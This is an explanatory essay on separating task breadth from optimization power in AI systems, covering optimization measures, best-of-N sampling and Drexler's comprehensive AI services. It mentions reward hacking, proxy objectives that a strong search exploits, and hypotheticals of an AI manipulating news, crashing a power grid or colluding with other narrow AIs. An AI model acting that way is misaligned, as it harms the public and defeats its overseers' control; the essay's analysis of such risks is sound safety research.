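# Task breadth and optimization power as separate dimensions of AI system design

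## What is the difference between a narrow task and weak optimization?

Task breadth is how much counts towards an AI system's success, how much the system has information about, and how much it can affect. Optimization power is how far a process pushes outcomes towards those its objective ranks highest, compared with what would happen without the process. Many systems with narrow tasks are strong optimizers, but people who study AI safety often use "narrow" to mean both a narrow task and weak optimization, as though the first implied the second.

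Chess programs are the clearest case. Stockfish, a free chess engine, has a setting that limits its strength to anywhere from 1320 to 3190 Elo, according to *UCI & Commands*, its list of options. Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how they will score against each other. (Stockfish's developers anchor their ratings to a list for computer programs, so the numbers match human ratings only roughly.) The lowest setting gives a casual player a decent game, and the highest would beat the world champion. By the usual Elo formula, the 1,870-point gap means the lowest setting would score about one point in 47,000 games against the highest. Both settings play the same game, with the same rules and the same definition of a win, so the task is equally narrow at either strength.

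An *objective* ranks outcomes from worse to better. In chess, a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss. *Search* is any process for finding something that ranks high. A chess engine searches by considering a move, the replies to it, and the replies to those, then keeping the line that comes out best. Training a neural network, which happens before anyone uses it, also amounts to a search through possible networks. Developers repeatedly adjust the network's internal numbers to improve a numerical score, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). AlphaZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind revealed in 2017, searched in both ways. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, recounts how AlphaZero began training with equal weight on every opening move, however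 bad, and gradually narrowed to openings that people have played for centuries. After less than 24 hours of training, it could decisively beat Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion.

A system's *search effort* is how much computation it uses, how many candidates it tries, or how many moves it looks ahead. Its optimization power, which some researchers measure in bits, is what that effort achieves. The two usually rise together, but not always. Another Stockfish setting, Skill Level, makes the engine examine several lines of play and then, with some probability, choose a weaker move, which weakens its play without reducing its search effort.

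In chess, the objective is exactly what people want, which is to win. Most tasks are harder to specify. Nobody can express "a good conversation" as a number, so developers have the system optimize a *proxy objective*, something measurable that tends to go along with one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler (2019) mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. A long conversation is some evidence that a person is getting something out of it, but it could also mean that a lonely person can't stop using the chatbot. Proxies also cause problems in testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that people who build tests for AI systems now count reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in the test,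 among their leading concerns.

### What makes a task narrow

A task can be broad in some respects and narrow in others. One respect is *objective breadth*, which is how much of the world, and how long a period, counts towards success. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the narrow end as a job that a system can finish within a limited region of space and time, with limited effort, and whose score does not keep climbing as more effort goes in. Translating a page fits this description, but maximizing a company's profits does not, because the company can always seek more profit in another quarter or another market.

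*Knowledge breadth* is how many subjects a system has information about and can reason about. Translation is a narrow task that can require broad knowledge. The translator Drexler describes only turns one string of text into another, but to do this very well it would need some chemistry for chemistry textbooks, some history for histories, and a fair grasp of human motives for nearly everything else. He points to a Google system that translated between 12 pairs of languages with a single network, no larger than the one Google had used for a single pair. Researchers found that in the network's internal codes, sentences with the same meaning lay close together, whatever their language, and sentences with different meanings lay well apart. Training on translation had therefore given the network something like a representation of meaning. No one showed that it had learned any chemistry, though,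 and in 2019 a translator with knowledge of every subject was still a projection. General-purpose language models now commonly combine narrow tasks with broad knowledge. The same model can translate a contract and then explain a chemical reaction, so any narrowness comes from what someone asks it to do rather than from what it knows.

Drexler thinks wide knowledge is harmless in itself when a system applies it to translation or to planning a city's transport. But he says the risks could be enormous if an autonomous corporation used similar knowledge to pursue unconstrained profit. The main difference is that the corporation's objective is far broader.

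*Reach* is what the system can affect, such as a game board, a text box, a computer network, or a billion people's feeds. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade a property similar to reach, which they call "efficacy". Their grade combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. They distinguish simulated environments, environments where a human has to act on the system's output, and physical ones. On their scale of 0 to 5, near-total control of a simulation and slight influence on the physical world both score 3, though they admit the weights are rough. They give the example of a program that recommends trades and one that executes millions of dollars' worth of them. The two may have the same objective and information, but the second can do much more damage. The *International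 AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that whether an AI system could undermine human control depends partly on the tools and resources it can access, such as critical infrastructure.

Arbital lists giving an AI a bounded task and *mild optimization* as separate research problems, alongside keeping the AI ignorant of something (such as the contents of your basement) and limiting how it can interact with the world. Mild optimization is the problem of building an AI that, when told to paint one car pink, does so and stops, rather than filling the universe with pink cars for a higher score. This is a separate problem because a small task doesn't guarantee a modest search.

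An AI with a truly narrow objective would gain nothing from a second pink car, so the trouble seems to come from an objective that was broader than the instruction. The car painter's safety then depends on whether its designers wrote an objective whose value stops increasing once one car is pink, and the stronger the search, the less room they have for error.

### Breadth against optimization power

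Several classifications of AI systems already separate breadth from strength. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a grid that Morris and colleagues drew up in 2023, with depth of performance on one axis and breadth, either narrow or general, on the other. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it. AlphaZero, Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, share the top narrow cell, for systems that outperform every human. ChatGPT is in the general column, at the level of an unskilled person. The grid ranks performance against people, which is close to optimization power but not the same. AlphaZero and Stockfish share a cell even though AlphaZero beat Stockfish decisively. The grid has no higher level for a system that has passed the best human, though the system's search can keep getting stronger.

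Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object instead that breadth comes in degrees. They replace the choice between narrow and general with five levels, from an agent that has mastered a single game to one that covers every cognitive task people perform. But their profiles can easily miss how strong a system is at its task. They give AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, a 1 for generality, a 1 for efficacy and a 2 for goal complexity, the lowest marks on each among the four systems they profile. AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players, but it looks less capable than ChatGPT-3.5 because none of the scales measures how good its moves are.

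Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, ask whether a system can be very capable and still narrow, and they define both capability and generality in a toy world where these can be measured. An agent moves about a grid and must reach a goal square without falling into a pit. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random would succeed on it. When the agent's success rate is plotted against difficulty, capability is the area under the curve and generality is how steeply the curve falls, so a general agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby counts as general but not very capable, while one that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is a specialist. This is a thin notion of generality, since it measures even coverage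 of one sort of puzzle rather than knowledge of both chemistry and Greek, but it does show that capability and generality can vary separately. Burden and Hernández-Orallo don't consider the two wholly independent, because a system that specializes may have less computation left for other tasks, and one that gains control over its surroundings may find new things it can do there.

With familiar systems in place of grid-walkers, the two dimensions give four cases.

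| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow task** | Thermostat, spam filter | AlphaZero |
| **Broad task** | Chatbot answering a casual question | Frontier model working as an agent |

A thermostat compares one number with another and flips a switch. The chatbot has information about nearly every subject, but a person who asks it for a recipe gets roughly the first decent answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that such everyday requests very often do not need state-of-the-art intelligence. "Weak" here describes the search at the moment of use, since training the chatbot took an enormous search. The agent in the last cell may be the same model with tools and hours in which to try something, check the result and try again. It knows barely more than the chatbot, but it searches more and can affect more of the world.

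The table is cruder than the definitions because it combines the parts of breadth into a single row label. A self-driving car fits the table badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's cars a 2 for generality but a 4 for efficacy, since a car that can only drive can still kill someone.

Debates about losing control of AI are mostly about the strong systems in the right-hand column, and those that are also broad get most of the attention. Weak systems can do harm too, by failing at their jobs or by serving people with bad aims, but nobody expects one as weak as a thermostat to escape human control. The Singapore Consensus describes systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says those high in all three are the hardest to align or control. Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from combining all three at superhuman levels, and wants the companies to build powerful tools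 without that combination.

People disagree more about systems that combine a narrow task with strong optimization. The Singapore Consensus calls AlphaFold easy to control, and says that even a future car that drives better than every human would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because its generality would be low. The record so far supports this view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists chess, Go, shogi and protein structure prediction as tasks on which AI has been superhuman (since the 1990s for chess), and none of these systems has escaped human control. But the game-playing systems are easy cases. AlphaZero's objective ends when the game does, it has no information about anything off the board, and it can move only the pieces. We can't tell from its good behaviour which of these restrictions kept it under control.

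### Comprehensive AI services

The best-known case for relying on narrow systems is Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published as a report in 2019. Much of the writing on superintelligence at the time, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, pictured a single agent that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. Drexler proposed that general capability could come instead from a growing collection of task-focused systems, including some that develop new ones. Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, said that the C in CAIS plays the role of the G in AGI. A *service*, in this model, delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded time and resources. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but they would be products of the system rather than its centre.

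Drexler thinks that a service that is safe because it is narrow can stay safe when it searches much harder. He thinks strong optimization can even make it safer, provided that the task is bounded and that resource use and side effects are both penalized. AlphaZero is a poor test of this because it is narrow in every respect. His translator is a better one. Its objective is narrow, but he wants it to know as much as possible about the world and about people, and millions might read what it writes. A stronger search for the highest-scoring translation could make use of both that knowledge and that readership.

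## How is the strength of optimization measured?

The best-known measure is how unlikely an equally good result would have been without any optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure ranks every possible outcome from worst to best. If p is the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one the process achieved, the optimization power is −log₂ p bits. A result at the edge of the top half scores one bit, and each further halving of p adds another, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw odds become unwieldy. For example, even a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would be far too few to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

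*Draft: Introduction to Optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) gives an example in which someone flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. There are eight equally likely sequences. Only one has three heads, so getting it scores three bits. Four have at least two heads, so a sequence with exactly two scores one bit, whichever coin came up tails. One head scores about 0.2 bits, because seven of the eight sequences do at least that well, and no heads scores zero.

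The measure needs a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which is how probable each outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. Without a ranking, every outcome looks remarkable. Any sequence of thirty coin flips has about one chance in a billion, and it would count as 30 bits of optimization if somebody had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by crediting a process with a preference only when doing so shortens the whole description of what you observe. For the coins it doesn't, because describing the supposed preference takes as long as listing the flips.

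Yudkowsky did not equate bits of optimization with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, optimized chess positions very strongly, but it was not cross-domain. Yudkowsky pointed out that Kasparov could have won by kicking it off the table. Evolution works across many domains, having produced both bees that build hives and beavers that build dams, but it is not efficient, because it needs millions of real trials. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) compares Yudkowsky's definition with older ones that each covered half of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote of achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and Ray Kurzweil of making the best use of limited resources. The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing a system's achievements by its resources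 makes little sense, since outputs seldom rise in proportion to inputs. His objection concerns efficiency and doesn't affect the definition's separation of breadth from strength.

### Best-of-N sampling

The baseline is easiest to identify when someone selects among a language model's outputs, because it is what the model writes without selection. In *best-of-N sampling*, a program generates N candidate answers, scores each with a proxy objective and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy is often a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. With N = 1,024, the chosen answer is on average about 1/1,025 of the way down from the top of everything the model might have written, ranked by proxy score, which is about 10 bits of optimization.

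Researchers who train language models usually report a different number, the *KL divergence*. For each possible output, take its probability after optimization, divide by its probability before, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that the optimized system produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes the KL divergence as measuring "how much optimization we have done". For best-of-N sampling it is at most

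ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 1,024 this gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits.

The two figures differ because best-of-N sampling only sometimes returns an answer from the top 1/N. Suppose a program kept generating answers until one fell in the top 1/1,024. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call this rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and they show that its KL divergence is exactly the logarithm of 1,024, which is 10 bits. It needs 1,024 tries on average, the same number as best-of-1,024. But about 37% of fixed batches of 1,024 contain nothing from the top 1/1,024, so the best answer in those batches ranks lower. Best-of-N sampling therefore multiplies the probability of the very best answer by nearly 1,024 and the probabilities of slightly worse ones by less. Averaging over these smaller factors lowers the KL divergence by almost exactly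 one nat, or 1.44 bits, which is the difference between the two figures.

| Candidates (N) | log₂ N | KL divergence at most (nats) | KL divergence at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 3.17 | 4.6 |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 5.93 | 8.6 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | 14.4 |

The compute needed for brute-force optimization grows quickly, since each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. With reinforcement learning, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats before the results people wanted began to get worse. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-N would take about 60,000 candidates per answer.

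For years, researchers treated the formula as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, and that it is nearly exact only when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With ten tries, the chance of getting only bad outputs is 1 in 1,024, so more tries can barely improve the result. The true KL divergence is just under one bit, but the formula gives two bits and keeps rising with more tries. The formula also overestimates the divergence for real models on questions like "What is the capital of France?", where it was already well above the true value at about 20 samples.

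The size of N also limits how much error a faulty proxy can introduce. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the fact that best-of-N sampling can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of N. If the reward model's comparisons are wrong at some rate on ordinary outputs, they are wrong at no more than N times that rate on the selected ones. With an error rate of 1%, best-of-10 guarantees a rate of at most 10%, but best-of-100 guarantees nothing because the bound reaches 100%. This is the worst case, and the errors might not be concentrated in the outputs that get selected. Still, the guarantee weakens as N grows, so it is useful to know how many bits of optimization a system has applied even when the task hasn't changed.

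KL divergence is much less useful for comparing different optimization methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against the same kind of reward model by best-of-N sampling and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to get a similar improvement. KL divergence measures how far a system has moved in any direction, so it includes changes that have nothing to do with the score, such as preferring one synonym to another. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by how far each had raised the proxy score, which is closer to Yudkowsky's measure because his bits count only movement up the ranking.

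### Power and effort

Bits of optimization measure a result, not the effort it took. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and a co-author, imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores far more bits.

In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *How to Measure Optimisation Power* (2012), one critic objected that the measure gives the highest score to exhaustive search, which mindlessly tries every option and so always finds the best. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. If a machine needs ten years to finish its search and someone will destroy it after one, it achieves nothing and scores zero. This seems right, but it means that an algorithm has no optimization power by itself, and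 that the same program has more power when it runs on a faster computer.

Effort is usually easier to observe than power, so people often use it as a stand-in. Computation is the easiest kind of effort to count, and it applies to nearly every kind of system, which is partly why lawmakers have used it for thresholds. But it doesn't account for the quality of the algorithm, and a better algorithm gets more bits of optimization from the same computation. It also doesn't account for what the computation is used for, since a weather simulation can occupy a supercomputer for hours without choosing anything.

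Search depth, the number of steps a system looks ahead, works well for comparing two versions of one chess engine. The comparison fails when the engines evaluate positions differently, because a deep search that evaluates positions poorly will lead to bad ones. Search depth also can't be measured for a language model that answers straight away, because it has no explicit search tree.

Counting rounds of selection captures how improvements build on each other, but not how much each round achieves. Suppose a program enters 1,024 candidates in a knockout tournament. After ten rounds, it has the same winner as best-of-1,024 sampling, which is about 10 bits of optimization. If it also makes altered copies of the survivors after each round, later rounds can start from candidates better than any in the original group, and ten rounds may reach results that best-of-N sampling would need billions of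 tries to find. Reinforcement learning is similar because each step changes the model produced by the previous step, whereas best-of-N sampling stays close to the original model, as Gao and colleagues explain. Without a penalty, KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in their experiments.

Optimization effort can also come at different times. Yudkowsky noted that the programmers only had to build Deep Blue once, while Deep Blue had to search afresh in every game. Developers of language models can likewise choose between search during training and search at run time. OpenAI found that WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, did better when it wrote 64 answers and kept the best than when reinforcement learning had trained it to write one good answer. Writing 64 answers takes extra compute on every question for as long as people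 use the model, whereas reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute once, during training.

Developers can also turn run-time search into training. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta did this with Llama 2, using the winners of best-of-N sampling as examples for further training. A model that learned perfectly from the winners would write an answer of that quality on its first try, without searching. Its optimization strength would be several bits measured against the old model's output, but zero measured against its own ordinary output. People who call a chatbot a weak optimizer because it does little searching at run time are using the second baseline, which already includes everything that the training achieved.

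### How the task limits the score

Breadth and optimization power are not fully independent, because a task with few possible outcomes leaves little to optimize. If there are M outcomes and the baseline treats them as equally likely, the best has a probability of 1/M, and no search can score more than log₂ M bits. A thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off gets at most one bit per decision. In noughts and crosses, the first player chooses from nine squares, then from seven, five, three and one. That allows at most 945 sequences of moves against any given way of replying, so even a supercomputer could score no more than about 10 bits a game.

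Chess, by contrast, has a very high maximum score for such a narrow task. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a single move allows about 5 bits of optimization, and a player who makes 40 moves in a game could score about 200 bits. Finding a 200-bit result by best-of-N sampling would take about 10⁶⁰ tries. Real engines score less than 200 bits because many positions have several good moves and there are many ways to win.

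For design tasks the cap hardly matters. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, which allows 432 bits. Yet finding one protein that binds to one target is a narrow task by ordinary standards. A text of 1,000 words, with 50,000 choices for each, would allow more than 15,000 bits, but nearly all of those texts are gibberish, which a sensible baseline would exclude.

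The cap is log₂ M only when the outcomes are equally likely. Beirami and colleagues built a model with five outputs, the best of which had a probability of 1 in 10,000. Five equally likely outputs would allow at most 2.3 bits of optimization, but selecting this one takes 13.3 bits. The KL divergence soon levelled off, then rose again at around 10,000 samples, when the search began to find the rare output. A short list of options can therefore allow strong optimization if the best option would rarely occur without it.

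A bounded objective, like the one the car painter was meant to have, also limits measured optimization power. If one plan in a thousand ends with a single pink car, and the objective really ranks those plans equally, the painter cannot score more than 10 bits, however much it searches. Objective breadth affects optimization power here through how finely the objective distinguishes between outcomes. A protein designer's objective is also narrow, but if it rewards every tiny improvement, the only limit is the best possible protein.

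### Objections and later proposals

The most serious objection is that the number depends on the baseline, and often there is no obvious one. Altair gives the example of a rocket that brings samples back to Earth from a distant planet. Their arrival scores a great many bits if they could equally well have ended up anywhere between the two planets. It scores fewer if the baseline is all the paths that a rocket with that much fuel could have taken from that launch site, and hardly any if you already know that the engineers designed it to reach Earth. Assuming more about a system makes its results look less optimized. The intended baseline is a world without the optimizer, but to imagine that world you first have to decide which part of the real one is the optimizer. This is easy for a chess engine or a language model. It is much harder for an AI agent that trades with, hires and persuades people,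 since no one can say how the same people would have behaved without it.

Bits are also hard to compare across domains. Armstrong discussed a program that has to print as low a number as possible and prints 0. This scores 33 bits if the printer can show ten digits and 66 if it can show twenty, although the problem is no harder. In the discussion of *How to Measure Optimisation Power*, another critic compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. Subtraction is trivial, while no known method solves the logical problem quickly in every case. But one can choose examples of each for which a random guess is equally likely to be right, and solving either then scores the same number of bits. So 50 bits in chess and 50 bits in protein design do not indicate equal ability, let alone equal danger.

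The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong observed that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One reader replied that the small gain is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions are already worth 99% of the maximum, the first bit of optimization gets nearly all the value and the next hundred add almost nothing, however hard the AI has searched. That defends the measure as a description of the search, but anyone worried about consequences also needs to know how much the outcomes differ in value.

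MacDermott and his co-author tried to repair this by using *utilities*, numbers that represent how much better one outcome is than another. Like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, utilities have no natural unit or zero point, so a good measure shouldn't change when someone changes either. One attempt measured every outcome relative to the worst, but adding a terrible outcome that would never happen changed the score. Another built on work by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had shown that maximizing utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a certain code. The pair found that the resulting "bits" were units of utility, so multiplying all the utilities by ten also multiplied the measured optimization by ten.

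Later in 2023 the pair proved that the difficulty was general. They listed six properties that a measure based on utilities ought to have:

- It changes smoothly as probabilities and utilities change.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
- It is zero when expected utility, the average weighted by probability, is the same as in the baseline.
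- It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
- The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its possible results.

Any measure with all six properties is expected utility on a chosen scale, with zero set at the baseline, so it provides no information beyond expected utility. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this result because it lacks three of the properties, but one of those gaps means that a process could raise its score by taking gambles that lower expected utility. For example, suppose three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely at the baseline. An action that guarantees the outcome worth 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of 0 or 4 scores 0.79 bits on average, even though its expected utility is only 2.

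The proof doesn't rule out measures that lack one of the properties. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested measuring optimization by the smallest change to the baseline, in KL divergence, that would have been enough to do at least as well. Changes that don't help add nothing to this measure, so it avoids the main problem with using KL divergence directly. It lacks only the last property on the list, the one about averaging over gambles. One reader also questioned the fifth property, arguing that if optimization power is about how hard an outcome is to achieve, it needn't rise with how desirable the outcome is. For example, robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may bring in less money than a menial job, but it could easily take more skill.

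*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead measures how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. Rescaling the goal doesn't change the result, which is zero for anything the system can't influence. The paper applies the measure only to small simulated problems. It also measures something slightly different from the strength of optimization, since a system might pursue a goal very predictably and still be bad at achieving it.

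Other recent work on AI risk treats strength as an adjustable parameter. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an optimizer has a power k. At k = 0 it leaves the probabilities of different states of the world unchanged, and as k grows, the average value by its own standards approaches the highest possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter for "optimization pressure", and lowering it keeps an agent's behaviour closer to a baseline. These definitions are enough to prove what happens as a given optimizer gets stronger with its objective held fixed, but they don't provide a way to measure the strength of an existing system.

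## Does the case for comprehensive AI services assume weak optimization?

The case for comprehensive AI services does not assume weak optimization. Drexler calls the development of strong optimization power "a given" and argues that it can make AI services safer. But his argument assumes, without stating it, that a service's score accounts for nearly every harm that a search could cause to raise that score. A stronger search requires a more complete score, so optimization power still matters to the argument.

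### Drexler's argument

Drexler expects strong optimization to make AI systems less dangerous when their tasks are bounded, because it removes abilities that the task doesn't need. A race car can't carry a load of passengers because engineers have optimized it for speed. In the same way, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route, since that ability would use computation without improving translation. Drexler thinks people fear optimization power because they picture it serving open-ended goals, with few limits on resources.

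He attaches two conditions. The objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and the score must charge for the resources a service uses and for its unintended effects on people. He considers both conditions natural for AI services. The argument runs through several chapters of his report, and in steps it looks like this:

1. A service has a bounded objective, so only results within a limited region, period and scope count towards its score.
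2. Effects outside those limits earn nothing, so optimization doesn't push the service towards them.
3. The score also charges for resources and for unintended effects that matter to people.
4. Abilities, information and planning that the task doesn't need use up resources, so optimization removes them.
5. Developers control what information, memory and computation a service gets, and it can't use what it lacks.
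6. Broad knowledge doesn't broaden a bounded task such as translation.
7. Stronger optimization cuts waste and side effects more thoroughly.
8. Therefore, strong optimization of a service tends to reduce risk.

The charge for resources is meant to shape the system as well as save money, so developers can set the price of computation well above its market price. Drexler writes that optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Finding a strange plan with surprising side effects takes planning, and a service that is charged heavily for planning will do little more of it than the task needs.

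The limits on information don't depend on the score. A system given only physics data, with no human language in it, could not work out the contents of a Wikipedia article. Drexler says such limits apply at any level of intelligence. He accepts that a service might perform tasks its developers don't know about, and claims only that these won't be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its objective. This doesn't rule out a harmful shortcut that raises the score, because such a shortcut is neither wasteful nor irrelevant to the objective.

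The comparison with vehicles also supports less than it seems to. Many AI services search for solutions themselves, whereas a race car is only the product of its engineers' search. So the comparison suggests that a finished system will lack abilities it doesn't need, though whether this is true of AI systems is an empirical question. It doesn't suggest that the remaining abilities are harmless, since a race car with no room for passengers can still kill someone standing on the track.

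### Strong services or weak ones?

Some readers have interpreted the model as assuming weak optimization. Richard Ngo, summarizing it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler, wrote that CAIS would contain "no entity optimising extremely hard towards its goals", at least not in the sense that worried most people in AI safety. Out of context, this sounds like a claim that every service searches weakly.

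But the reasons Ngo lists have little to do with how hard the services search. One is that each service is specialized and myopic, meaning it aims to do well in the current episode and not over the whole future. Another is that a system of many agents, which may compete with and criticize one another, need not pursue any single goal. He also reports Drexler's view that there won't be much demand for unified AIs, because collections of services will do large jobs just as well. All of this could be true of services that search extremely hard for the best translation or circuit design. Ngo revised his summary after Drexler commented on drafts, though he warned that he had probably still misrepresented Drexler in places.

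Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote a summary closer to Drexler's own wording. Shah described services as superintelligent at their tasks and strongly optimized, and he attributed their safety to the limits of the task. A service with nothing to gain after its deadline would have no reason to plan long-term. Training would also tend to eliminate any habit of searching for outlandish strategies, since the search would usually fail and take effort away from the task.

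*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which draws diagrams of several proposals for safe AI, describes each service as having limited resources and optimizing only a short-term goal. Such services can still be strong optimizers. For example, a chess engine running on a phone has limited resources but beats every human player.

Drexler's text supports Shah's reading. Drexler's chapter on the subject is titled "Strong optimization can strongly constrain AI capabilities, behavior, and effects", and he repeatedly extends the claim to superintelligent-level optimization. In emails to Shah, who later published parts of them with permission, Drexler said many people had come to see flexible optimization itself as the problem, when it typically constrains a system's behaviour. He considered flexible computation simply useful for bounded tasks, however far ahead the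 system plans and however much knowledge it needs.

Drexler expects strong optimization to be dangerous when his conditions are not met. He imagines a system that can read and write anything on the internet and is trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make the bet pay. He also says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

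*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a case for narrow systems that does assume they are weak. It argues that people might operate narrow AI agents safely if limits on the agents' capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. Developers could train an agent on a limited dataset, restrict its actions to its own domain, such as driving a car, and have a separate AI without goals check whether a proposed action could cause harm. It also warns that narrow AIs might collude even with these safeguards. This kind of argument gets weaker as the agents become more capable, whereas Drexler's is supposed to get stronger.

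### What the score leaves out

Suppose a service designs industrial cleaning fluids. It scores each formula on how well it cleans, what it costs and every toxic effect that chemists have thought to include. Now suppose that 1% of possible formulas leave a residue that harms people in a way the score omits, and that these formulas clean so well that they outscore all the others. The service picks its formula by best-of-N sampling from random candidates. It will choose a harmful formula unless all N are harmless, so the probability of harm is

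1 − 0.99ᴺ.

With 10 candidates this is 9.6%, and with 1,000 it is 99.996%. The task is equally narrow in both cases, because the service has the same objective and information and can affect the same things, and only the number of candidates it searches differs. The table also shows what happens if the chemists improve the score until it misses only one formula in 10,000.

| Candidates (N) | Chance of harm if the score misses 1 formula in 100 | Chance of harm if it misses 1 in 10,000 |
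|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | Practically 100% | 99.995% |

The example depends on the harmful formulas having the highest scores. If their scores had the same average and spread as the others', the chance of choosing a harmful one would stay at 1% however hard the service searched. If the score counted the harm and ranked those formulas last, a stronger search would be safer, as Drexler says. A formula picked at random would still be harmful 1% of the time, but the best of ten random picks would be harmful only if all ten were, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰.

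Improving the score a hundredfold lets the service search more candidates safely, but searching a hundred times as many brings the risk back. To keep the chance of harm at 1%, the share of formulas that the score misses must be inversely proportional to N, or about 1 in 100,000 for a search over 1,000 candidates and 1 in 100 million for a search over a million. The service may therefore need a better score next year if it searches more candidates, even if its job stays the same.

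The example is simplified because the candidates are random and the exploit always wins. A real search may never find the harmful formulas, or it may move directly toward them because each small step in their direction raises the score.

### Do Drexler's conditions rule this out?

Bounding the objective doesn't help with the cleaning fluid. Suppose the residue makes people ill ten years later, and the service's objective covers only the design it delivers this week. As Drexler points out, remote and long-term effects then contribute nothing to the score, so the service has no reason to aim at them. But it also has no reason to avoid them, so it could still deliver a fluid that makes people ill as a by-product of cleaning well.

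Only the penalty for unintended effects can make the service avoid the residue, so that penalty has to cover all the harm, including harm to people who never bought the product and harm that occurs after the service has stopped running. A service that meets both of Drexler's conditions therefore has a broader objective than its task suggests, because its penalties cover much more of the world than its rewards do.

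The charge for resources also helps, by discouraging long searches. Suppose the service has already found the best harmless formula, and a harmful one would score 1,000 points more. Each further candidate has a 1% chance of being harmful, so it would raise the score by an average of 10 points. If the charge for generating a candidate were more than 10 points, a service that knew these odds would stop. If the charge were less, the service would continue until it found a harmful formula, which would take 100 more candidates on average.

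Drexler's argument does involve weak optimization here, since a high enough penalty on computation shortens the search. But the penalty limits effort rather than power. A better algorithm might find the harmful formula after five tries instead of 100, and then even a penalty of 100 points per candidate wouldn't protect anyone. A high penalty also makes the service worse at finding good harmless formulas, so its developers have a reason to lower the penalty.

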